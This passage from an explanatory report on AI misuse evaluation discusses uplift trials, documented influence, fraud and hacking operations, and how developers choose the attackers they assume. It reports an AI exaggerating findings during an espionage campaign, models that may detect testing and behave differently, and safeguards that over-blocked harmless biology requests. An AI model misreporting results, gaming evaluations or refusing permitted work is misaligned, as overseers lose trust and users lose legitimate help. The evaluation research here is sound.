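| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
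| The better of the two, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI helped people, but the two together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Some of this shortfall may be due to chance, because picking the better of two scores afterwards favours a score that chance has raised. If people and AI were equally good and each average came from 50 people or the equivalent, chance would raise the better score by about 0.08. That is about a third of the overall deficit of 0.23, but far too little to explain the deficit of 0.54.

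Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it. They describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues on two tasks, with the AI right 73% of the time on each. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI did alone.

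This fits the biology results, where novices scored close to chance on some of the tests and the models scored much higher. It also suggests that trained biologists might add something to a model that novices can't, at least while they know more than it does.

The review can't establish whether a human helps or hinders the model in misuse. Most of its experiments predate the chatbots that attackers would use now, and it excluded tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, including any that need both planning and physical work. The effect it found for creative work, such as writing, is based on only 34 measurements and could be zero. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is only one way to combine the two.

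Another way is to pool separate answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI systems together did better than either alone, because they made different mistakes. A team of trained attackers could pool its judgements with a model's in the same way. A novice whose answers are barely better than guesses would add little.

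Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the review underestimates people because the experiments gave them little chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical experiment had a single session, about 30 questions, no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included experiments that gave any participants feedback on their performance.

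In those ten, the combination scored 0.12 above the better of people and AI, compared with 0.17 below it in the rest. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with the combination scoring 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. An explanation may only make a wrong answer more convincing unless people can find out that the answer was wrong.

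None of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback, so other differences between the experiments might explain this. If the argument is right, hackers can learn when to trust the model because they get quick feedback. Someone writing propaganda or planning laboratory work could go on misjudging it for much longer.

### Testing people, AI and both

In their 2026 proposal for misuse studies, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, AI alone, and people with AI. The first and last give the uplift ratio. Adding AI alone gives a second ratio:

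S = performance of people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone

A synergy ratio above 1 means that people and AI together do better than either people or AI alone. On Zhang and colleagues' pathogen test, the uplift ratio was 4.0 and the synergy ratio, measured against the average model, was 1.0. On the molecular biology test, the synergy ratio against the best model was 0.51. AI can therefore help novices greatly even when they use it poorly.

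A synergy ratio below 1 is not reassuring, because an attacker who realises that their own changes are making the results worse can stop making them. If AI alone scores 49% and people with AI score 25%, an evaluator who reports only the 25% has measured what these people did with the model, but an attacker could get 49% by copying its answers.

Testing AI alone also helps explain why trials disagree. Vaccaro and colleagues list public studies of uplift, including two by Anthropic on planning tasks related to biological weapons. One trial found an uplift ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other found 1.5. The participants, the scoring or chance could have caused the difference. If both trials had reported the model's score alone, readers could at least see whether the second version of the task was harder for it.

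Testing the AI alone is easier because it needs no participants, but a single prompt is a poor comparison for a person who has hours and several models. For a fair comparison, evaluators should also run the model as an agent with tools and a similar amount of time. For laboratory work, there may be no way to test AI alone. The nearest equivalent would be a person who follows the model's instructions exactly and makes no decisions, although that person's poor technique could still make a good plan fail.

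None of the three conditions reveals whether people's trouble with AI is temporary. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying how much training participants have had with the model, and a fourth group of trained users would do this. Suppose that people alone score 5%, untrained people with AI score 17% and AI alone scores 35%. The result for trained people would then change how an evaluator should read the other three:

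| Trained people with AI | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| 17% | This training doesn't help, so the untrained group may be a fair guide to more practised users |
| 35% | People have learned not to get in the way, and testing AI alone is a good guide to what they could achieve |
| 45% | Trained people add something of their own, and testing AI alone understates the danger |

The training would have to improve people's use of AI without teaching them the subject. Researchers could have them answer practice questions with the model and then show them which of its answers were right, so that they learn where it tends to fail. The control group should see the same practice questions and answers, in case people pick up some biology from them. Researchers should also assign the training at random instead of comparing heavy users of AI with everyone else.

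The main objection is that such a study would be expensive, because distinguishing 17% accuracy from 25% takes about 400 independent answers in each group, and more if each person gives many answers. A cheaper version would test the explanation that Zhang and colleagues favour. Researchers could tell half of the participants with AI to submit the model's answer unless they find a reliable source that contradicts it, and let the other half do as they like. If that instruction closed most of the gap between these participants and the model alone, the low scores of untrained novices would be a poor basis for calling a model safe, since an attacker could follow the same advice without any training.

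## What recorded operations show about attacker effort

Investigators' records of attackers caught using AI show how those attackers divided the work between people and models. One of the best-documented cases is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its operators started using AI partway through the campaign. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren compare the operation before and after that change.

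### DC Weekly before and after AI

The operation used DC Weekly to pass off invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, as American journalism. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Most of the site's content was ordinary news taken from elsewhere, which made it look like a working newspaper.

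Wack and colleagues downloaded a nearly complete archive of the site before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year. They could trace every article from before 20 September to one of a few other websites, from which the operators had copied the text almost word for word. From that day the wording was new, but the articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere the same day. One article from 20 September also contained a note saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

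After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day. The operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline. The researchers couldn't rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time. The increase is a little puzzling, because copying an article is at least as quick as having AI rewrite it. One likely explanation is that AI gave the operators more articles to use. They had mostly copied sites that shared their politics, but with AI they could add their own slant to a Fox News report or translate a story from Russian state media.

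To measure the range of subjects, Wack and colleagues estimated how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics, and calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article on topic i. An article about a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as the article spreads more evenly over more topics. The average score rose 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45. This is weaker evidence of breadth than it looks, because the score measures the mix of topics within each article. Thirty articles on thirty separate subjects would average 0. The wider choice of sources is more direct evidence. The site also gave more attention to guns, crime and international news in October than in June. The increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

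A few DC Weekly articles contained notes from the model that revealed the operators' instructions, which were to take a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO and to favour Republicans. Other notes scored the importance of a story, and the operators presumably used these scores to choose what to publish. People therefore set the political line, while AI rewrote the articles and probably helped to select them. Nobody can have proofread every article, since any editor would have deleted the notes. For its routine content, DC Weekly resembled an attacker who writes a careful prompt and publishes whatever comes out, whereas Goldstein and colleagues imagined propagandists who discard the failed outputs.

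The lack of editing doesn't seem to have made the site much less persuasive or credible. Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Readers rated their agreement with the article's main claim and the credibility of the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513), which implies a margin of error of about 0.036 either way. A large loss of credibility is therefore unlikely for these 20 articles. The researchers' margins of error don't account for the choice of articles, so another ten from each period might have done better or worse.

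### The gain that a single article can't show

An experiment that compares one AI article with one human article measures only the last part of this product:

total persuasion = number of articles × readers per article × effect per reader

If the other two parts stay the same, 2.4 times as many articles produce 2.4 times as much persuasion. Each article could then lose up to 58% of its effect without reducing the operation's total persuasion. An evaluator who tested single articles would record that loss and conclude that AI had made the propagandist less effective.

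Wack and colleagues had no data on readership, however, so the extra articles may have divided the same audience rather than enlarged it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Among the nine influence operations in the report, state media with existing radio or television channels reached the widest genuine audiences. Publishing more articles helps an attacker more when they have an audience, although DC Weekly's extra articles may have helped just by making the site look real.

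Researchers could measure volume by giving teams with and without AI a week each and counting the articles that meet a set standard. They would have to estimate readership separately.

### Operations with a staff

Other influence operations have relied much more on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local researchers, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of what the centre published seemed to be the recruits' own research, though the operators used ChatGPT to forge documents and write scripts for audio recordings. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly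 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, using ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI said both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

Some propagandists still rely on copying. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a supposed Israeli institute that Russian operators promoted with AI-written social media posts. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* adds that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website came from elsewhere online, and that OpenAI's models hadn't written the site's content.

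Anthropic found several operations that had added Claude to existing newsrooms with human editors. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts for a local radio station. The operator also had Claude grade the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. A test that scores AI-written propaganda would not measure this help with managing staff.

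The clearest example of curation comes from fraud. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks, these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. Nobody selected Claude's replies before they went out, and the company sent about 2.4 million messages this way. It also hired real people, about one for every three AI characters, to make video calls and do other things that Claude couldn't. When these workers had to write a message, a cheaper model offered three replies and the worker picked one, which is best-of-three selection by a person.

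### What hackers kept for themselves

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort.

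People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

If people do 10 to 20% of the work and the rest takes none of their time, the same staff can run five to ten times as many attacks. That probably overstates the increase, because Anthropic estimated the human share from the activity it could see in Claude. The estimate leaves out any hours people spent elsewhere, for example on choosing targets or building the software that coordinated the attack. The group also seems to have handed its access to other teams afterwards.

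Some of the remaining human work was checking Claude's findings, which it often exaggerated. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or secrets that were already public. A person can test a password immediately, but deciding whether a document is worth stealing takes judgement, which a practice network with a fixed goal doesn't test.

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen criminals and individual activists adopt this way of working. One French-speaking activist, apparently alone, targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. In the cases Anthropic describes, people still chose targets, decided how to make money from a break-in and reviewed the results. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step of the operation. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the worst attacker is the one with the most independent agent.

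The activist's campaign also ran for a month on access keys stolen from paying AI customers. A GPT-6.2 Astra attack on a test network cost $168, but an attacker using stolen keys doesn't pay that cost and is limited instead by how long the keys keep working.

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separated high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. The difference was orchestration, meaning how well they organised AI agents and tools to work together. Trials usually sort participants by their knowledge of hacking, as RAND's chatbot trial did. If Anthropic is right, researchers should also record whether participants can set up and manage several agents.

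### Faster and cheaper, with familiar methods

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learns about attacks from the organisations that suffer them, whichever AI model the attackers used. On 24 November 2026 it announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that attackers with AI agents worked faster and more cheaply than people without them, searched more thoroughly and learned immediately from failures. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked.

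This supports using tests that measure time, cost and persistence. An evaluation that tests only whether a model can discover a new method of attack could miss a model that makes ordinary attacks much cheaper. The agents' ability to learn from failure also fits the hacking experiment by Wei and colleagues.

The NCSC also described these attacks as noisy, meaning that defenders can easily notice them. Tests without active defenders therefore probably overstate how successful current attackers would be. The NCSC warned that future tools may be quieter.

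Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a criminal who switches to AI adds to the number of AI-assisted attacks without adding to the total.

### Biology and the missing cases

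There is much less public evidence about biological misuse. Anthropic describes five cases of research that could serve either medicine or weapons, and believes that no company had published such evidence before. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

The people in these cases were working scientists. One exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about planning experiments, analysing data and writing up results. Anthropic's filters confined this person to its weakest models, which the company judged had given limited, mostly clerical help. Another used the more capable Claude Opus 5, through an unauthorised reseller, to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. In a third case, a developer designed a platform serving dozens of life scientists to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts,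 the operator returned within days, which a safeguard test would miss if it treated a ban as the end of an attack.

None of the five cases resembles a lone novice trying to build a weapon. That says little about whether such people exist, because they would be rare even if AI helped them a great deal. If attempts occur independently at a steady rate, then

chance of no attempts = e^(−rate × years)

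Righetti's figures imply at most one attempt every 22 years by people with relevant doctorates. At that rate, the chance of seeing no attempts in four years is 83%. If AI had doubled the rate, the chance would be 70%, and if AI had multiplied it by five, 40%. Four years without an attempt is therefore only weak evidence that AI hasn't doubled the rate. Without Righetti's estimate, the record alone rules out only rates above 0.75 attempts per year, or one every 16 months, at the usual 95% level. These calculations assume that every attempt becomes public and that the models have been equally useful for all four years.

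### Who gets into the records

Careless attackers are easier to catch, so recorded cases can overrepresent them. As a made-up example, if half of all operators were careful, and investigators caught 40% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones, only one recorded operator in nine would be careful. DC Weekly's unedited notes may reflect this bias, since an operation that proofread its articles would have left fewer signs of AI. Propagandists as a whole may therefore edit more than those who have been caught.

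Companies then choose which cases to publish, which can have the opposite effect. Anthropic states that its published cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. The operations readers see in such reports will be more elaborate, on average, than those the company's investigators see.

Records of operations rarely include people who gave up early, so most would-be attackers could still behave like ordinary users even though the recorded ones were persistent.

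Each company also sees only its own part of the work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI mostly saw the Russian operators writing reports to their superiors and usually did not see them creating campaign material. The operators may have written that material themselves or used another company's model. No company can watch an attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. Victims and government agencies can detect those attacks, but they usually can't tell how the attackers divided the work between themselves and the model.

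The records also lag behind the technology. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. No record includes a control group. DC Weekly comes closest because the same operation ran both with and without AI. For the other operations, investigators have to guess what the attackers would have done without AI.

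### Tests that resemble the known attackers

| Attacker | Division of work | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Website such as DC Weekly | People set the slant; AI rewrites articles, with little or no proofreading | Average output from a carefully written prompt, combined with the number of articles per week |
| State broadcaster or front organisation | Staff choose topics, edit, and find outlets; AI helps with many tasks | Human-machine team against the same staff without AI, with the same deadline |
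| Large-scale chat fraud | AI holds most conversations; workers choose among suggested replies for the others | AI alone, scored on whole conversations, plus best-of-three with an ordinary worker as judge |
| Hackers with AI agents, alone or in groups | People choose targets and approve important steps; agents do most of the rest | Agents with large token budgets, a human operator, many targets and active defenders |
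| Trained biologists | Scientists plan and carry out the work; AI helps with design, analysis and writing | Long trial with trained scientists, with and without AI |
| Lone novice in biology | No clear public case | The records don't favour any design |

Recorded operations give the strongest support to the test with hacking agents, because Anthropic and the NCSC observed the attacks from different vantage points and both found agents doing work that used to take people much longer. The support is weak for biology, where five cases from one company show that some trained scientists use these models persistently. That is a good reason to include such people in trials, but it doesn't show that a future attacker would be one of them.

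## Which attacker a release decision should assume

A company has to decide whether to release an AI model before it knows who will try to misuse it. Recorded attackers range from careless website operators to state-sponsored hackers, and safeguards strict enough to stop the most capable of them would hinder many honest users. The company therefore has to decide which attackers it is worried about, and whether it can learn anything about them from its studies.

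A trial with today's volunteers measures how well people use AI now, but a release decision usually depends on how well they would use the same model after years of practice. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies often conflate the two.

How far ahead a company has to predict attackers' abilities depends on how it releases the model. If it keeps the model on its own servers and repeats its trials twice a year, as METR's researcher proposed, it only has to guess how much attackers will improve in the next six months. If it lets people download the model, its guess has to cover the whole time anyone might use it.

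### Why trial results go out of date

Users improve with practice even if the model stays the same, so a trial that finds no uplift is reassuring only for a limited time, and nobody knows how long.

The model can also change during the study. A researcher planning a hacking trial noticed that a public model had started refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If such a change reaches all participants at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of versions. If it reaches some participants before others, the AI group hasn't all received the same treatment. Longer trials run a greater risk of both problems, but only a long trial can represent a persistent attacker. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers a fixed version for the whole study.

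When a new model comes out, researchers can simply rerun an automated test, but to repeat the trial they have to recruit new participants. By then, the control group's tools may have improved too.

Missing documentation makes it hard to tell which attacker a study represented. One interviewee said that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Researchers expected never to publish three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, for commercial or security reasons. Published studies also have gaps. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 as an example of a report that left out important methods for safety reasons.

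Even a well-documented trial covers only some of the ways to cause harm, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Paskov and colleagues conclude that decisions should be based on several studies with different designs. One interviewee also proposed recording, before a trial starts, what experts think each possible result would mean for the real world. That would make it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies use these results internally.

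### Decisions made when tests couldn't rule out harm

Anthropic faced such a decision in May 2025. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which groups of about ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and another group also had Opus 4 without its safeguards. The control group's plans earned about 25% of the available points and the plans written with Opus 4 earned about 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable.

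Although the result was in the acceptable range, Anthropic decided that it was too close to the limit to rule out a serious risk. It released the model with stricter safeguards and better protection against theft. The caution was reasonable, since with about ten people in each group the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. The threshold of 5 was also impossible to reach in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and the ratio therefore could not exceed 4. The trial represented an attacker with two days to spend, so it did not measure what a more persistent one could gain.

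OpenAI made a similar choice that summer for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run programs. It treated the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help an attacker. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

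A company that bases release decisions on what tests can't rule out will restrict a model more readily after a small trial than after a large one, because the small trial leaves more uncertainty. This gives the company a reason to pay for better studies. It also means that stricter safeguards don't prove to outsiders that a model is dangerous.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of a downloadable model

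OpenAI couldn't rely on later safeguards when it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, because anyone could download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone with the weights can remove the safeguards and train the model further, and the developer has no way to notice.

OpenAI therefore simulated an attacker with the weights, skilled staff and plenty of computing power. It trained the model to do as well as it could on biology and hacking tasks, then compared the result with other models. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High level. According to Zhang's thesis, the gap between gpt-oss-120b and o3 on a test of practical biological knowledge was only 1.2 percentage points. Two Chinese models that people could already download did about as well. OpenAI accepted in its report that releasing gpt-oss could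 add some new biological capability, but went ahead.

An important part of the argument for release is that one more model makes little difference if attackers can already download an equally good one. But this can be true of every release in a long series while the series as a whole gives attackers a great deal. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, since each study measures a small change from a starting point that keeps moving. A developer can guard against it by also comparing each model with a fixed reference, such as what people could do in 2022.

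Even a test like OpenAI's can underestimate what attackers will eventually achieve. It used the training methods and software of 2025, but someone could apply the methods of 2028 to the same weights. The developer would have to leave a margin for later methods, but there is no established way to set its size.

### Attackers in the newest system cards

Anthropic now considers at least two kinds of attacker in biology. According to Zhang, its policy for known weapons refers to individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new kinds of weapon, its example is a moderately resourced team with expert support. Anthropic calls the corresponding capability levels CB-1 and CB-2.

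The same model can look safe if the assumed attacker is a novice but worrying if the attacker already has expertise or resources. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people with existing expertise. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

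Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two trials with human participants and testing by experts. In the trial on virology protocols, the average score was 0.27 in the control group and 0.68 for people who used Mythos Preview as an agent, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card. The ratio of 2.5 is almost the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier, but the tasks were different, so the models weren't necessarily equally helpful. People with Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A plan with four critical errors would presumably fail unless its author found and corrected them.

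For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic tested a stronger attacker. The system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes an exercise with two scenarios and 16 participants in each, who had 16 hours. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other concerned rare earths. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

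Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Fifteen eight-hour days are 120 hours, or 7.5 times what the participants had. That ratio depends on the graders' estimate of what would have happened without AI, and is not a measured speedup. A better report also takes longer to reproduce, so the increase between models may reflect quality as well as speed. Of the 32 participants, 27 also thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model. A comparison with equally qualified teams without AI could have tested both opinions, although the RAND exercise showed that a precise answer requires many teams.

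The card describes a model that is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas are new and which details matter. Experts can supply some of that judgement, which is a good reason to include them. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 didn't reach CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted the company to state what score would have changed its mind. The complaint is fair, because without such a score outsiders can't check whether Anthropic applies the same standard to each new model.

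Automated tests involve an assumed budget too. In one test of Mythos 5.1, the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50, to design RNA sequences. The people it was compared with could spend up to three hours. AISI gave models a hundred times as many tokens on its practice networks. More tokens might not have helped with the RNA task, but an attacker could afford to try using more.

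For hacking, OpenAI assumes an attacker who may contribute very little. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that a Critical model, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown weaknesses in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI had earlier announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, so it was again acting on a possibility its tests had not excluded.

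The definition depends more on what the model can do alone than on how much a person gains from it. That makes sense if an unskilled user can just give the model a target. It also removes the need for a control group, but the test then can't measure how much time or money the model saves a professional hacker. AISI's Zero Energy attacks were the same kind of test, run with Astra's cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary users get a more restricted product. OpenAI combines trained refusals with filters and later detection of misuse, and says it has strengthened these measures with every launch since February.

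Zhang records that Google's safety framework of September 2025 refers to "low to medium resourced actors" in biology and related fields, a phrase that could describe three students or a funded laboratory. Google reasoned that the people who would gain most from a model's help were unlikely to be able to steal it. The attacker Google assumes therefore affects both what it tests and how well it guards the model's weights.

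### Too strict or too late

Supporters of worst-case testing can argue that a mistake about a downloadable model lasts much longer than one about a hosted model, because the developer can't correct it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has overlooked a group of attackers who would cause an average of one disaster per hundred years while they can use the model. If the developer hosts the model and blocks the group after six months, the expected number of disasters is 0.005. If the group can download the model and use it for five years, the expected number is 0.05, which is ten times as high even though the attackers are equally capable.

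A developer that hosts its model can base its first decision on a test of typical users and revise it as it learns more. This works well for common harms such as fraud, because cases soon appear. In the example, however, there is a 99.5% chance that no disaster happens in the first six months, so the developer would have to discover its mistake through another study or by noticing suspicious use. If it does neither, being able to change the safeguards doesn't help. A promise to revise the decision is therefore worth more if it includes a date for the next trial.

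The objection to worst-case testing is that it can lead a company to restrict a useful AI model because of attacks that hardly anyone would make the effort to carry out. Clymer and colleagues' time-cost model addresses this by estimating how many attackers would persist, but those estimates are largely guesses. A company can also exaggerate the danger if it tests without a control group and assumes an attacker who hardly needs AI, such as a state weapons programme.

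Strict assumptions about attackers can lead a developer to block harmless requests, as happened with Anthropic's biology safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85% because the safeguards were stopping too many harmless ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to bar work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had evidently decided that most of the requests it had been blocking were acceptable, but researchers had lost some use of the model in the meantime.

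But Anthropic could undo that mistake. A developer that withholds a safe model's weights can publish them later, but it can't withdraw a dangerous model's weights once they are public. This favours caution when the evidence is unclear, though strict rules aren't always easy to remove. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures by acting too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves differently under test, worst-case and typical-user studies could both miss dangerous abilities.

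Companies that host their models can assume different attackers for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and hacking and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can then assume a capable attacker when it sets Fable's safeguards and still give approved vaccine researchers the model's full abilities. The arrangement depends on checking applicants properly and preventing other people from using approved accounts, which is difficult given the resellers and stolen access keys described in Anthropic's own misuse reports.

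Developers of downloadable models can't divide their users in this way once the weights are public. They have the strongest reason to test their models against a determined attacker who retrains them, but Zhang found that major developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not disclosed which attackers they considered.

### What a study should report

A study can't settle which attacker a company should worry about, but it can let readers see which attacker it tested. They need at least the following details:

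| Detail | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Skill | Participants' education and practical experience in the subject, and how the researchers checked it |
| Training | Practice with AI before and during the study, and whether the control group received the same lessons |
| Attempts | How many attempts people or models could make, how many they used, and whether a failure affected the next attempt |
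| Selection rule | Who or what chose the final output, from how many, and whether the researchers scored it on new data |
| Time | Hours allowed and hours used, and when successful participants finished |
| Cost | Spending on AI, equipment and staff, including the token budget of any automated test |
| Team size | Number of people, their roles, and any help from experts outside the team |
| Safeguards | Which model version participants used, which safeguards were on, and how often they got in the way |
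| Control group | Its tools, time, team size and selection rule, and whether anyone used AI against the rules |

In a test without human participants, skill and training mean those of the people who wrote the prompts and built the tools. If there was no control group, researchers should say so and explain how they estimated what people could do without AI.

Almost none of this information would help anyone build a weapon, so security is a poor reason to leave it out. For sensitive details, such as the exact tasks, Paskov and colleagues suggest giving different readers different levels of access. A company could publish the number of participants, the hours and the selection rule, and show the tasks only to independent reviewers.
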